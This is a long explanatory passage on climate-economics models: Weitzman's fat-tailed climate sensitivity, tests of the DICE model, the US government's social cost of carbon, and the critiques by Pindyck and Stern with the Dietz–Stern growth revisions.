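Weitzman combined the damage function with three probability distributions for climate sensitivity. All three put a 50% chance on values above 3°C and a 15% chance on values above 4.5°C. They differ only in how quickly higher values become rare. The normal distribution has a thin tail, the Pareto distribution has a fat one, and the lognormal lies between them.

If greenhouse gases settle at 750 parts per million, the chance of eventually passing 6°C is between 18 and 20% with all three distributions, so the shape of the tail hardly matters at that threshold. But the chance of passing 12°C is 2.3% with the Pareto distribution, 0.4% with the lognormal and less than 0.1% with the normal. A modeller cannot use data on moderate warming to choose among the three.

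To value these risks, Weitzman deliberately kept his assumptions simple. He assumed that consumption grows by 2% a year and that climate change does no harm for 150 years, then causes the whole loss at once and permanently. He set δ at zero and η at 3, which gives a discount rate of 6%, slightly higher than Nordhaus's. At that rate, $100 in 150 years is worth about one cent today, so a low discount rate cannot explain the results.

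With the DICE damage function, people would pay practically nothing to avoid even 1,000 parts per million. With Weitzman's function and the lognormal distribution, they would give up 2.4% of their consumption forever to avoid 550 parts per million, and 42% to avoid 750.

Nearly all of the 42% comes from the tail. Weitzman's formula implies that more than 90% of the expected loss of welfare comes from warming above 12°C, which has a probability of 0.4%. About a third comes from warming of 18°C or more, with a probability of roughly 1 in 8,600. Weitzman chose 18°C as an arbitrary upper limit on warming. Lowering the limit to 12°C cuts the payment from 42% to 9%, and raising the limit to 24°C increases the payment to 62%.

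Other changes matter just as much:

| Change to the base case at 750 parts per million | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Thin tail (normal) | 19% |
| Fat tail (Pareto) | 73% |
| η = 2 | 12% |
| η = 4 | 78% |
| Growth of 1% a year | 84% |
| Growth of 3% a year | 5% |
| Damage arrives after 100 years | 75% |
| Damage arrives after 200 years | 11% |
| Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2 | 1% |

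The last row suggests that the debate over discounting still matters when the tail is fat. It uses Weitzman's own damage function and a discount rate of 5.5%, slightly lower than in the base case, yet the payment almost disappears because the rate is made up differently. A high δ only discounts the future, while a high η also makes people more afraid of disaster. Two modellers who use almost the same discount rate can therefore disagree widely about catastrophe.

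Weitzman argued that economists could not give reliable advice about catastrophic warming while equally plausible assumptions produced such different answers. He did not claim that 42% was the right figure, and he warned that his model left out almost everything about how the climate and the economy change over time.

### Producing a disaster in DICE

Weitzman's example was simplified, and a full model might behave differently. In 2010, Ackerman and colleagues tested this in DICE-2007. They removed two limits that prevent extreme results, a maximum temperature and a minimum capital stock, and drew two inputs at random.

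For climate sensitivity, they fitted a lognormal distribution to estimates from the IPCC and Weitzman, with a median of about 3°C, a 5% chance of exceeding 7°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 10°C. For the damage exponent, which Nordhaus had set at 2, they drew values from 1 to 5, with 2 the most likely. They based the climate sensitivity distribution on a good deal of research, but described the one for the damage exponent as "arbitrary" and "fact-free", and said that other modellers' choices were no better.

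The averages barely changed. Over 500,000 draws, the lowest consumption per person at any time in the next 600 years averaged $6,610, against $6,620 in the standard model. Both are close to the starting level, because in most runs people only get richer. The best time to finish eliminating emissions was 180 years away instead of 200. The averages also stayed the same as the number of draws increased, so there was no sign of the endless growth in Weitzman's theorem. In DICE, the combination of high sensitivity and a high exponent causes very large but finite losses, and it is too rare to move the average much.

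The averages don't show the results of the worst combinations of exponent and climate sensitivity. With an exponent of 2 or 3, consumption never falls below its starting level, even at a climate sensitivity of 10°C. With an exponent of 4, it falls below that level from about midway between sensitivities of 3 and 10°C. With an exponent of 5, it falls throughout that range. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that DICE produces an economic disaster only when both the exponent and climate sensitivity are well above their standard values. This is consistent with Weitzman's example, in which the same uncertainty about temperature was worth nothing with DICE damages and 42% of consumption with his own.

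The recommended policy changes more easily. With an exponent of 4 or 5, the best plan ends emissions within a century, even at a sensitivity of 3°C. If the sensitivity is 10°C, that falls to within 30 years. With an exponent of 2, the best plan takes more than a century to end emissions, even at a sensitivity of 10°C.

This is compatible with the work on PAGE2002, where an exponent of 3 by itself raised the cost to a third of consumption, because the two groups measured different things. Dietz and colleagues compared consumption with what it would have been without climate change, while Ackerman's group asked whether people would become poorer than they are today. In an economy that grows for centuries, climate change can take a large share of consumption and still leave people richer than they are now.

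When Ackerman's group changed the exponent, they kept the coefficient a at 0.002838. This is a weakness, because a higher exponent then increased damage at 2.5°C as well as at high temperatures. The third column below shows how much damage increased at 2.5°C. The last column shows the temperature at which half of output would be lost if the loss at 2.5°C stayed at Nordhaus's figure.

| Exponent | Half of output lost at | Loss at 2.5°C | Half lost at, with the loss at 2.5°C held constant |
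|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19°C | 1.7% | 19°C |
| 3 | 7°C | 4.2% | 9.6°C |
| 4 | 4.5°C | 10% | 6.9°C |
| 5 | 3.5°C | 22% | 5.6°C |

(The second column gives the paper's own figures. The formula gives slightly lower temperatures for the last two, 4.3 and 3.2°C.)

An exponent of 5 therefore makes the damage curve steeper and also raises damage at 2.5°C, a temperature for which economists do have some estimates, to more than ten times Nordhaus's figure. If those estimates are right and only the shape of the curve is wrong, the same disaster would require more warming. The experiment still shows how much DICE's reassuring outlook depends on the exponent.

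### Insurance instead of an optimal policy

In 2007 the IPCC estimated that holding greenhouse gases to roughly 445 to 535 parts per million would cost at most 3% of world output in 2030. Avoiding 750 parts per million would be worth far more than that in Weitzman's base case, but less in the same model with Nordhaus's δ and η. A government's cost-benefit analysis could therefore support either adopting the limit or rejecting it, depending on the values of δ and η it used.

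In 2009 Ackerman, DeCanio and colleagues proposed in *Limitations of Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* that economists stop looking for the optimal policy. Scientific evidence about possible catastrophes would instead guide the choice of a maximum temperature or CO2 concentration. Economists would then work out the cheapest way to stay below it, design policies to do so, and study how countries could share the cost.

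They compared this to buying insurance. The chance of a house fire in a given year is a few tenths of a percent, but few people think that is a reason to go without cover. People accept that insurance costs more than it pays out on average, because it pays when they need the money most. By the same reasoning, an investment that prevents a climate disaster is worth more than its average return suggests, and an economist should discount its benefits at a lower rate than those of an ordinary investment.

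The proposal avoids several of the disputes above. Like any cost-effectiveness analysis, it doesn't require a damage function, and it also doesn't require a price for human lives and ecosystems. The discount rate matters less, because most of the costs of cutting emissions come much sooner than the climate damage. Ackerman and colleagues also expected the cost to be lower than in most models, because modellers usually assumed that firms already used energy as efficiently as they profitably could, and that clean technology would improve at a fixed pace whatever governments did.

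The comparison with insurance is loose. Weitzman pointed out that cutting emissions reduces the chance of disaster but compensates nobody if it happens anyway, whereas fire insurance pays for the damage without changing the chance of a fire. Another difference is that an insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from data on millions of houses.

Choosing a limit is harder than Ackerman and colleagues' proposal suggests. They would not let cost override a limit once a government has adopted it, but a stricter limit costs more, and no realistic limit is completely safe. On Weitzman's figures, stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million leaves a 0.3% chance of at least 6°C of warming with the lognormal distribution and 2% with the Pareto. At 550, the chances are 3% and 6%. To choose between 450 and 550, a government has to decide how much to pay to make a disaster less likely, without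 knowing which distribution is right.

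## 2010 to 2013: Pindyck's argument that the models tell us very little

American regulators needed a price for carbon whether or not economists could agree on one, because an executive order requires federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of each regulation. Before 2008, agencies put no value on reducing CO2 emissions, according to *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, 2011). Over the next two years, they used various figures. In one rule, the Department of Transportation valued a tonne of CO2 at $2 when it counted only damage within the United States and at $33 when it counted damage worldwide.

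In 2010 the Interagency Working Group, a committee of federal departments and White House offices, replaced these figures with a single set. The group's central estimate of $21 became Pindyck's main target in 2013.

### How the government got $21

In its *Technical Support Document* (2010), the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with the same five scenarios for population, output and emissions, the same three discount rates and the same probability distribution for climate sensitivity. It left everything else, including the damage functions, as the modellers had built it. That made 45 combinations, each with 10,000 random draws. The group then averaged the results for each discount rate, giving every model and scenario equal weight.

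For climate sensitivity, the group used Roe and Baker's distribution, adjusted to have a median of 3°C, a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5°C, and a maximum of 10°C. This gave a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7.1°C, close to the 7.2°C typical of published studies. Three other distributions met the same conditions, but the value with a 5% chance of being exceeded was lower in each, between 5.2 and 6.0°C.

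The group took its discount rates mainly from financial markets. The central rate of 3% is close to the after-tax return on safe government bonds. The 5% rate is nearer the return on shares, which would be appropriate if climate damage is greatest when the economy is doing well. The 2.5% rate allows for uncertainty about future interest rates. Because the group applied these fixed rates to dollars and did not calculate utility, a dollar lost in a given year counted the same whether the world was ruined or prosperous.

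The table shows the average SCC for 2010 across the five scenarios:

| | 5% discount rate | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9 | $28 | $42 |
| PAGE | $7 | $30 | $49 |
| FUND | −$1 | $6 | $14 |
| All three | $5 | $21 | $35 |

The $21 figure is the average, at the central rate, of two models that put the SCC at almost $30 and one, FUND, that put it at $6. FUND is the only one of the three without an allowance for catastrophe, and leaving it out would have raised the average to $29. To represent severe outcomes, the group published a fourth value, $65, which 5% of the draws exceeded at a 3% discount rate.

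In May 2013 the group quietly raised its estimates (Hallerman, 2013, *Gov't Ups Estimates for Carbon's Social, Econ Costs*). The central value for a tonne emitted in 2010 became $33, or $32 after a correction that November, and the value for 2020 rose from $26 to $43. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013) attributes the whole increase to newer versions of the three models, since the group kept its scenarios, discount rates and distribution for climate sensitivity the same. In FUND, much of the change came from correcting an equation that let savings on heating grow without limit as the planet warmed. In PAGE, Hope assumed that people would adapt less successfully, which he estimated raised the SCC by about 30%.

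### Freedom over the discount rate

In the subtitle of his 2013 paper, Pindyck asks what the models tell us, and he opens the abstract with the answer, "Very little." He supports this with several claims, some much better founded than others.

He begins with δ and η, the parameters for time preference and for the curvature of utility. He thinks economists cannot settle δ on ethical grounds. In his example, John saves a tenth of his income to help educate his unborn grandchildren, while Jane, who earns the same, spends everything on sports cars, boats and wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but Pindyck thinks this expresses their personal values rather than a principle of economics. He would even allow a negative δ for someone who believes that human character is improving and that later generations therefore deserve more weight. For η, he considers values from about 1.5 to at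 least 4 reasonable as a description of people's behaviour, and 1 to 3 as a measure of how much a policymaker dislikes inequality between generations. Quoting a colleague who said, "I can make a model tie my shoe laces," he concludes that a modeller can obtain almost any SCC.

The government's results support his claim about the size of the effect. Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% raises the average SCC about sevenfold. At 5%, FUND gives a negative SCC, which would mean that an extra tonne of CO2 does more good than harm.

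But this is a weak objection to the models themselves. Anyone who compares a cost today with a benefit in 2150 has to decide how much the later benefit counts, with or without an IAM. Two people who disagree about δ can run the same model to find out how much their disagreement changes the result.

### Unknown feedbacks

Pindyck next turns to climate sensitivity. In Roe and Baker's formula, a small error in the feedback strength f changes sensitivity in proportion to 1/(1 − f)², so the same error matters about three times as much when f is 0.8 as when it is 0.65. Roe and Baker assumed that f follows a normal distribution, but Pindyck points out that nobody knows whether it does, or what its average and spread are. He cites an argument by the climate scientists Myles Allen and David Frame that an upper limit on sensitivity may be unknowable. He thinks nobody knows enough even to say that sensitivity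 has a 5% chance of exceeding 7°C.

This claim has held up less well than the others. The IPCC's current very likely range for climate sensitivity ends at 5°C, so climate scientists have learned something about the upper tail since 2013.

The shape of that tail also made little difference to the case for strict policy in Pindyck's own work. In *The Climate Policy Dilemma*, Pindyck (2012) asked what share of consumption people should give up, now and forever, to limit warming in 2100 to 3°C. He compared three probability distributions for warming, each with a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 2.1°C. The share was highest under the thin-tailed distribution and lowest under Roe and Baker's very fat-tailed one. With the same mean and standard deviation, the fat-tailed distribution puts more probability between 1 and 4°C and less between 5 and 8°C. The extreme temperatures in its tail are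 too improbable to offset this difference.

The assumed damage mattered more. Pindyck calls a policy stringent if it costs more than 2 or 3% of GDP a year. In an earlier study with the thin-tailed distribution, the payment stayed below 2% for almost any η between 1 and 4 once δ was at least 1%. When he doubled the effect of warming on economic growth, the payments roughly doubled, reaching almost 10% with δ at zero and η close to 1.

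### Damage functions without theory or data

Pindyck mainly accuses modellers of making up their damage functions. He attributes this to the lack of an economic theory from which to derive them, not to negligence. Tol introduced some of FUND's equations with the words "The assumed model is" and described one as ad hoc. If anything, Pindyck expects warming to slow economic growth, because countries that spend money on adapting to heat have less to invest. He cites a study of 136 countries by Dell, Jones and Olken in which higher temperatures reduced growth. However, Pindyck had found in earlier work that modelling damage to the growth rate of output, instead of its level, made little difference to how much people should pay to limit warming.

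Pindyck also says that the damage functions have no empirical foundation. That is too strong for moderate warming, because Nordhaus and Boyer had estimates of the damage to coasts, farming and health, although the largest item in their total came from expert opinion and their own adjustments. Pindyck accepts that economists have learned a lot about farming and mortality. But the economists' data cover small changes in weather over fairly short periods, so they cannot show what happens to an economy in the decades after 5°C of warming.

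He is right about high temperatures. The table compares the DICE-2007 function with two alternatives. One is an exponential function, exp(−βT²), which Weitzman had suggested to allow for larger losses. Here β is set to match DICE at 2.5°C. The other is Weitzman's later function, in which half of consumption is lost at 6°C.

| Warming | DICE-2007 | Exponential | Weitzman's later function |
|---|---|---|---|
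| 2.5°C | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5°C | 6.6% | 6.8% | 25% |
| 7°C | 12% | 13% | 73% |

We cannot tell from data on warming up to 2.5°C which of these damage functions is right at 7°C. The exponential function, which Pindyck presents as the more pessimistic choice, differs very little from DICE's.

Pindyck calls it "completely meaningless" to put 5 or 7°C into such a function. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon had given a milder warning in 2010, that damage estimates become far more uncertain above the moderate temperatures used to set them. The group also calculated that years with warming of no more than 3°C account for about 80% of the SCC in DICE at a discount rate of 5%, 55% at 3% and 45% at 2.5%. So at the central rate of 3%, more than half of the DICE estimate does not depend on the part of the curve that Pindyck considers meaningless. But if the true curve resembles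 Weitzman's, damage in the hotter years would be far larger and would dominate the total.

### The circular calibration

Modellers usually choose their parameters so that 2 to 4°C of warming costs between 1 and 4% of GDP. Nordhaus justified such numbers in 2008 by noting that the IPCC had put the loss at 1 to 5% of GDP for 4°C of warming. Pindyck points out that the IPCC took its range from a survey of several IAMs, which makes the justification "a bit circular."

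The DICE-2007 function gives a loss of 4.3% at 4°C, which is within the IPCC's range. But that range came from other models of the same kind, so the agreement is not independent support for DICE, especially if the models' builders drew on the same few damage studies. The IPCC's authority made the numbers look better established than they were.

The charge applies only to how Nordhaus defended his figures, which he first obtained from regional estimates and his survey of experts. Pindyck had also relied on the IPCC. For his 2012 calculations, he assumed that 4°C of warming would cost 3% of GDP in 2100, and he justified this figure as consistent with the IPCC.

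### Catastrophe and false precision

Pindyck writes both that IAMs ignore catastrophe and that we can learn nothing about it from them. The first claim is wrong for DICE and PAGE, which both include a cost for catastrophe. In an article for the Cato Institute, Pindyck also says that the government's simulations covered only the "most likely" scenarios, within the models' 90% confidence range. At most, this is true of the emissions scenarios. The simulations sampled climate sensitivities of up to 10°C, and the government's averages include every sample.

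Hope had gone further in the version of PAGE that the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon used in 2013. In each run of that version, a catastrophe either happens or does not. It becomes possible above a threshold of between 2 and 4°C, and each further degree adds 10 to 30 percentage points to its probability. If it happens, the European Union permanently loses another 5 to 25% of its GDP, and other regions lose amounts scaled from that. In one of the five scenarios, with a 3% discount rate, the median SCC for 2020 is $38, but a small number of very bad draws raise the average to $91, and 1% of the draws exceed $727.

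Pindyck's second statement still holds. Hope had to choose the threshold, the probabilities and the size of the loss, and running the model more times cannot show whether he chose well. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could destroy half of GDP will learn nothing about that risk from a model in which Hope limited the European loss to 25%.

Pindyck also calls catastrophe the most important driver of the SCC, because even an improbable event can raise the SCC considerably if the loss is large enough. This is a reasonable judgement, but he has not demonstrated it. Catastrophe could be the main driver, but whether it is depends on the probability and the loss, which he says nobody knows. In Weitzman's calculations, the tail accounted for nearly all of a 42% payment, but the payment fell to 1% with Nordhaus's δ and η.

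Pindyck's last charge is that IAMs create an illusion of precision. But the group was open about its doubts. It called the estimates provisional and asked agencies to consider all four values, from $5 to $65. Greenstone and colleagues, who had taken part in the work, wrote that the results depended heavily on assumptions that were hard to verify. The better criticism is that the published range is too narrow. The group varied the discount rate and climate sensitivity but kept each modeller's damage function unchanged, so the top value of $65, a 95th percentile, does not account for the possibility that all three functions are badly wrong at high temperatures. The estimate for 2020 then rose by more than 60% in three years because the modellers revised their equations.

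### Uncertain numbers or no information?

Pindyck's evidence easily supports the conclusion that the SCC is far more uncertain than a central value of $21 suggests. It also supports the stronger conclusion that the models contain no information about the probability or size of a catastrophe beyond what the modellers put in.

Pindyck's argument does not show that the models are close to useless for everything else. A model can give the wrong SCC and still show how the SCC depends on its inputs. Pindyck relies on this himself to explain the gap between Nordhaus and Stern. He also credits Nordhaus's first model with helping economists understand how emissions, temperature and output affect one another. In his article for the Cato Institute, he puts the SCC at probably $10 to $40 considering only the most likely outcomes, which is close to the government's averages. He would have little basis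 for that range if the models carried no information. He might answer that it only reflects common opinion about moderate warming, which could be mistaken, but he would then be conceding that there is some evidence, even if it is poor.

The usefulness of a rough number also depends on what would replace it. Before 2008 federal agencies had in effect used an SCC of zero, which almost no economist would defend. An SCC that is wrong by a factor of two may still be an improvement when agencies set fuel economy standards. But an estimate from models that contain no evidence about catastrophe is not much help in deciding how much to spend on preventing one.

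### Plausible outcomes and plausible probabilities

Pindyck proposes dropping the detailed model and assessing the risk of catastrophe directly. An economist would first list some catastrophic outcomes, perhaps only three or four, each expressed as a percentage loss of the world's productive capital. The economist would then give each outcome a plausible probability, by which Pindyck means one that a range of economists and climate scientists would accept, and calculate what it would be worth to prevent these outcomes or make them less likely. If the answer is large for all reasonable values of δ and η, it supports a stringent policy.

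Economists already study wars and depressions in a similar way, as random events that destroy part of the capital stock. They estimate how often these events occur and how large they are from a century or more of data. No climate catastrophe has yet occurred, so Pindyck compares the problem to nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Cold War analysts had no data or reliable models to estimate the probability of such a war. They considered plausible events, even unlikely ones, and he thinks the results helped governments judge the benefits of arms control agreements.

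A simple calculation shows how much his method depends on the chosen numbers. Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year, δ is zero and η is 2, and that a catastrophe, if it comes, permanently removes part of consumption from year 100 onwards. To eliminate the risk, people would give up the following shares of their consumption, now and forever:

| Probability of catastrophe | 30% loss | 80% loss |
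|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 9.8% |

The largest payment is more than thirty times the smallest. Raising δ to 1% cuts the largest from 9.8% to 3.8%. Someone could defend any of these inputs as plausible. Pindyck shows in his 2012 paper how far apart plausible probabilities can be. He cites one estimate of 50%, and others of 1 to 5%, for the chance that terrorists detonate a nuclear weapon in a major city within ten years.

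Pindyck's own method is also open to the charge of arbitrariness. He dismisses the damage figures for 2 to 3°C as common wisdom, but he too relies on agreement among experts to judge whether a probability is plausible. Nordhaus's 1994 survey of experts was very similar. To turn the result into a carbon tax, an economist also has to estimate how much a given cut in emissions lowers the probability of catastrophe. That requires some account of how emissions affect temperature and how temperature affects the risk, which is much of what an IAM contains.

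The advantage over DICE is that everyone can see the guesses. In the example above, only an 80% loss justifies spending more than 2% of consumption, so the experts would know to argue about whether such a loss is possible. Pindyck later ran a survey of this kind.

Pindyck also points out that climate change competes for money with other possible disasters, such as nuclear terrorism or an uncontrolled epidemic, which most writers on climate catastrophe leave out. If people would pay 10% of GDP to prevent any one of six or seven disasters, they probably would not pay 60 or 70% to prevent them all. The amount they would pay to prevent a climate catastrophe is therefore likely to fall once they consider the others. The other threats also have a smaller effect in the opposite direction, because they make people poorer on average and so raise the value of avoiding further losses.

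### A carbon tax now

In 2012 Pindyck left open whether governments should adopt a stringent climate policy. He thought the case for one would have to come from an analysis of catastrophe, and that nobody had yet shown that extreme warming would be catastrophic for the economy.

A year later he is clearer about what to do in the meantime. He rejects ignorance as a reason to wait and, like Ackerman and colleagues, compares cutting emissions to buying insurance. In the article for the Cato Institute, he recommends taking the government's estimate of about $20 a tonne as a "rough and politically acceptable lower bound" and imposing a carbon tax of that amount at once. He calculates that this would add about 20 cents to a gallon of gasoline. He wants to establish the principle that emitters should pay for the harm they cause, and governments could raise or lower the tax as they learn more. He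 says the possibility of catastrophe might justify as much as $200, but he has not tried to estimate the figure.

Almost all economists agree that emissions do net harm, so the argument for starting with some tax holds without the models. But the figure of $20 depends on them, and Pindyck's criticisms give no reason to treat it as a lower bound, because FUND put the SCC at only $6 with the same discount rate. The insurance argument does not lead to $20 either, because if catastrophe is the main reason to act, the right tax depends on how much a tax would reduce the risk, and 20 cents a gallon may reduce it very little.

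## 2013 to 2016: Stern's argument that the models assume the risk away

Pindyck's attack on the models appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Literature* as one by Stern. In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) argues that three groups of researchers understate the danger, each adding to the error of the last. Climate scientists leave out processes they cannot yet represent well. Researchers who study the effects of warming concentrate on the ones they can calculate. Economists then add assumptions about growth, damage and risk that "come close to assuming directly that the impacts and costs will be modest".

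### What the scientific models leave out

Climate models of the time generally omitted the methane that thawing permafrost and the sea bed could release, the collapse of ice sheets on land, and many interactions with ecosystems. They included some other dangers, such as a shutdown of the Atlantic currents or the dieback of the Amazon, but Stern suspected that they understated the range of possible outcomes. Most models also could not reproduce the rapid drying of the once-green Sahara several thousand years ago.

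Stern argues that "omissions from a model should not imply omissions from the argument," though he does not blame scientists for leaving out what they cannot model. If a modeller leaves out methane from permafrost, the calculation treats the harm from it as zero, which nobody believes is correct. Whoever uses the result should therefore add the missing risk back by judgement. Stern offers no method for deciding how much to add, so two people who follow his rule could still reach very different estimates.

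Stern also objects that researchers studying the impacts of climate change chose methods likely to produce small numbers. Some compared cold places with warm ones, assuming that a hotter Helsinki would be like Madrid. But most of the harm would come from droughts, floods and storms, which depend on how the whole climate changes. Others measured the effects of small temperature differences and extended the trend, so their estimates for 4°C depended almost entirely on the curve they chose. Others looked mainly at farming. Agriculture makes up about 15% of India's GDP, so losing a fifth of the harvest appears to reduce GDP by only 3%. That calculation leaves out a changed monsoon, rivers that no longer receive meltwater from the Himalayas, summers too hot for people to survive, and the migration that would follow. Stern thinks migration and the conflicts it causes could be among the worst consequences,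 and a peace treaty could not end such conflicts because the climate that caused them would stay changed.

Stern put the chance of eventually passing 4°C at 20 to 60% if emissions stayed on their path at the time, so he thought Weitzman's emphasis on fat tails could mislead people into seeing disaster as unlikely. This part of his case has weakened, since the hottest scenario climate modellers now use reaches 3.3°C by 2100. However, he was writing about eventual warming, not just warming by 2100, and he thought many of the effects might already be strong at 3°C.

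### Growth that warming cannot touch

Most of Stern's paper is about the economists. In a simplified form of the equation he criticises, output in year t is

Q = e^(gt) × (1 − Ω) × F(K, N, L)

where F is what capital, labour and land can produce with today's technology, Ω is the share that warming destroys, and g is the growth rate of technology. Growth of this kind is exogenous: the modeller fixes g beforehand, and nothing that happens to the climate can change it. Damage also depends only on the temperature in the same year. A terrible decade leaves almost no trace once it is over, except that people may have saved and invested a little less.

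Stern shows how much this matters with a table of output after 100 years, starting from 100:

| Growth a year | No damage | 5% loss | 20% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 256 | 216 | 135 |
| 2% | 724 | 688 | 579 | 362 |
| 3% | 1,922 | 1,826 | 1,538 | 961 |

If output starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, it reaches 724 after a century. If warming then destroys half of it, 362 remains, so with a constant population people are still 3.6 times as rich as people today. Warming would have to destroy 86% of output to bring them back to today's level, which takes about 47°C of warming under the DICE-2007 damage function. A modeller who chooses this growth rate and damage function has therefore assumed, before running the model, that future generations will be rich.

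The assumption of exogenous growth also raises the discount rate. In the Ramsey formula, with δ at 1.5% and η at 1.5, consumption growth of 2% gives a rate of 4.5%. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, the rate would be zero, and if it shrank by 2%, the rate would be −1.5%, so a dollar lost in the future would count for more than a dollar lost now. Assuming growth therefore makes future losses look small relative to future income, and discounting then shrinks them further. Stern also rejects market interest rates as a guide, because growth could turn out very different from what investors expect.

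Stern's argument shows that modellers had ruled out the possibility that warming would stop growth, though it doesn't prove that warming would do so. He calls strong exogenous growth "simply not credible" in a world of mass migration, conflict and ruined infrastructure, but he still needs an account of how warming would do lasting economic harm.

### Four routes to lasting harm

Stern suggests four ways climate change could damage an economy's ability to produce. Migration and conflict could break up institutions, networks and working relationships, which he calls social and organisational capital. Storms and rising seas could destroy buildings and machinery, or force people to abandon land. Equipment could survive but become less useful, as a reservoir would if the river that feeds it changed course or dried up. Finally, people could learn less. Farmers and fishers know how to work in the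 climate they grew up with, and that knowledge loses value when the climate changes. Firms that spend their investment budgets on repairs also learn less than firms that build something new.

Damage to learning can slow growth, and lasting damage to capital or productivity can build up in a similar way. The difference between a level effect and a growth effect becomes large over a century. The economy that would have reached 724 reaches 717 if warming takes 1% of output every year, but only 270, a loss of 63%, if warming takes one percentage point off the growth rate. If it takes off half a point, the economy reaches 443, a loss of 39%.

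### The evidence from hot years

The best-known evidence at the time that higher temperatures reduce economic growth came from *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (Dell, Jones and Olken, 2012). They compared hotter and cooler years within each of 125 countries, using weather records from 1950 to 2003. In poor countries, growth was about 1.3 percentage points lower in a year that was 1°C hotter. They found no robust effect in rich countries.

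A bad year alone cannot show whether the harm lasts. Suppose that heat ruins 1% of a country's output. If the effect is only on the level, the next harvest is normal, growth is a point higher than usual, and the two changes cancel. If the effect is on growth, there is no rebound and the country stays 1% poorer. Dell and colleagues therefore added up the effect of a hot year over the years that followed:

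| Later years included | Total effect on growth in poor countries | Same, allowing for rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 points | −1.3 points |
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| 10 | −1.2 | −0.9 (not statistically significant) |

The loss mostly did not reverse, which looks like a growth effect. Industrial output also fell in hot years, and irregular changes of national leader became more common, so the harm extended beyond farms. But Dell and colleagues call the evidence for growth effects only suggestive, and the last figure in the table is a reason for caution. They also note that a hot year differs from a hotter climate. Lasting heat could do less harm if people adapt, or more if water tables and soils deteriorate.

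Later work has strengthened the doubts. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, estimated 800 versions of the link between temperature and GDP. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *On the GDP-Temperature relationship and its relevance for climate damages* (2021), the best-performing models ranged from an 84% loss of GDP to a 359% gain. Models in which temperature affects the level of GDP, rather than its growth rate, gave a much narrower range, with losses of around 1 to 3%. Models that followed the effect over several years also supported level effects. Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2024), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, take the middle position that the effects last a long time but are not permanent.

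There is fair evidence that heat harms poor countries, but weak evidence that it permanently slows their growth. This weakens Stern's argument less than it may seem to, because he is concerned with mass migration and ruined infrastructure in a world 4°C warmer, and the records of ordinary hot years include neither. For the same reason, those records give his argument little support.

### Rebuilding DICE

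Two papers examined what would follow if Stern were right. Moyer, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Impacts on Economic Growth as Drivers of Uncertainty*, ran DICE with damage to productivity, and Stern reports that this changed the SCC greatly. Dietz and Stern (2015), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, changed how the model handled growth, the damage function and climate sensitivity. They kept δ at 1.5% and η at 1.5, as in the standard version, so their results could not be attributed to a near-zero δ, which Nordhaus had blamed for the Stern Review's conclusions.

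They modelled growth in two ways. In the first version, firms learn by investing, so knowledge grows with the stock of capital, and 30% of climate damage falls on capital. In the second, investment raises productivity directly, and 5% of the damage falls on productivity. That small share has a large effect because productivity in this version fades by only 1% a year, while capital wears out at 10%.

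They also replaced the standard damage function, in which 4°C of warming reduces output by 4%, with two alternatives. In Weitzman's function, output falls by half at 6°C. In the other, which they called "high" damage, it falls by half at 4°C. For climate sensitivity, they first used fixed values and then drew 500 values from a distribution with a mean of 2.9°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5.3°C.

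Without any climate policy, consumption per person in standard DICE grows more than fifteenfold between 2005 and 2205. It grows 13.3 times in the new capital model and 11.4 times in the new productivity model. Adding Weitzman's damage function lowers these figures to 8.3 and 5.8. With high damage, living standards in both new models peak before 2100 and end up around or below their present level, which is the kind of future Stern said climate-economy models excluded.

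The table gives the best carbon price for 2015 in each version, in 2005 dollars per tonne of CO2, and the share of emissions that the world should then eliminate by 2055. (Dietz and Stern state prices per tonne of carbon, which are 3.67 times higher.)

| Growth model | Damage function | Price, sensitivity fixed at 3°C | Price, sensitivity uncertain | Emissions cut in 2055, sensitivity uncertain |
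|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE | Standard | $12 | – | 27% (fixed at 3°C) |
| Damage to capital | Standard | $21 | $19 | 47% |
| Damage to capital | Weitzman | $25 | $28 | 63% |
| Damage to capital | High | $49 | $62 | 99% |
| Damage to productivity | Standard | $32 | $30 | 59% |
| Damage to productivity | Weitzman | $36 | $40 | 74% |
| Damage to productivity | High | $64 | $90 | 100% |

Changing the growth model alone raised the price from $12 to $21 or $32. Switching to Weitzman's damage function as well added only about $4, while the high damage function roughly doubled the price in both growth models. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity raised the price by 29% (capital) and 41% (productivity) with high damage and by about a tenth with Weitzman's function, but lowered it slightly with the standard one. The price fell in that case because more than half of the draws are below the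 mean, and damage under the standard function is too low at high temperatures for the extreme draws to offset them. Dietz and Stern did not report a version with steeper damage and standard growth, so we can't tell from their results how much the damage function alone would have changed the price.

Dietz and Stern's main estimates put the carbon price for 2015 at $32 to $103 a tonne of CO2 in 2012 dollars, rising to between $82 and $260 within two decades. The range covers the four versions of DICE with steeper damages and uncertain climate sensitivity. Standard DICE gives about $14 for 2015 on the same basis. With the higher prices, CO2 peaks at about 425 to 500 parts per million and expected warming stays at about 1.5 to 2°C. Under the best policy in standard DICE, CO2 rises to around 735 parts per million, with average warming of about 3.5°C.

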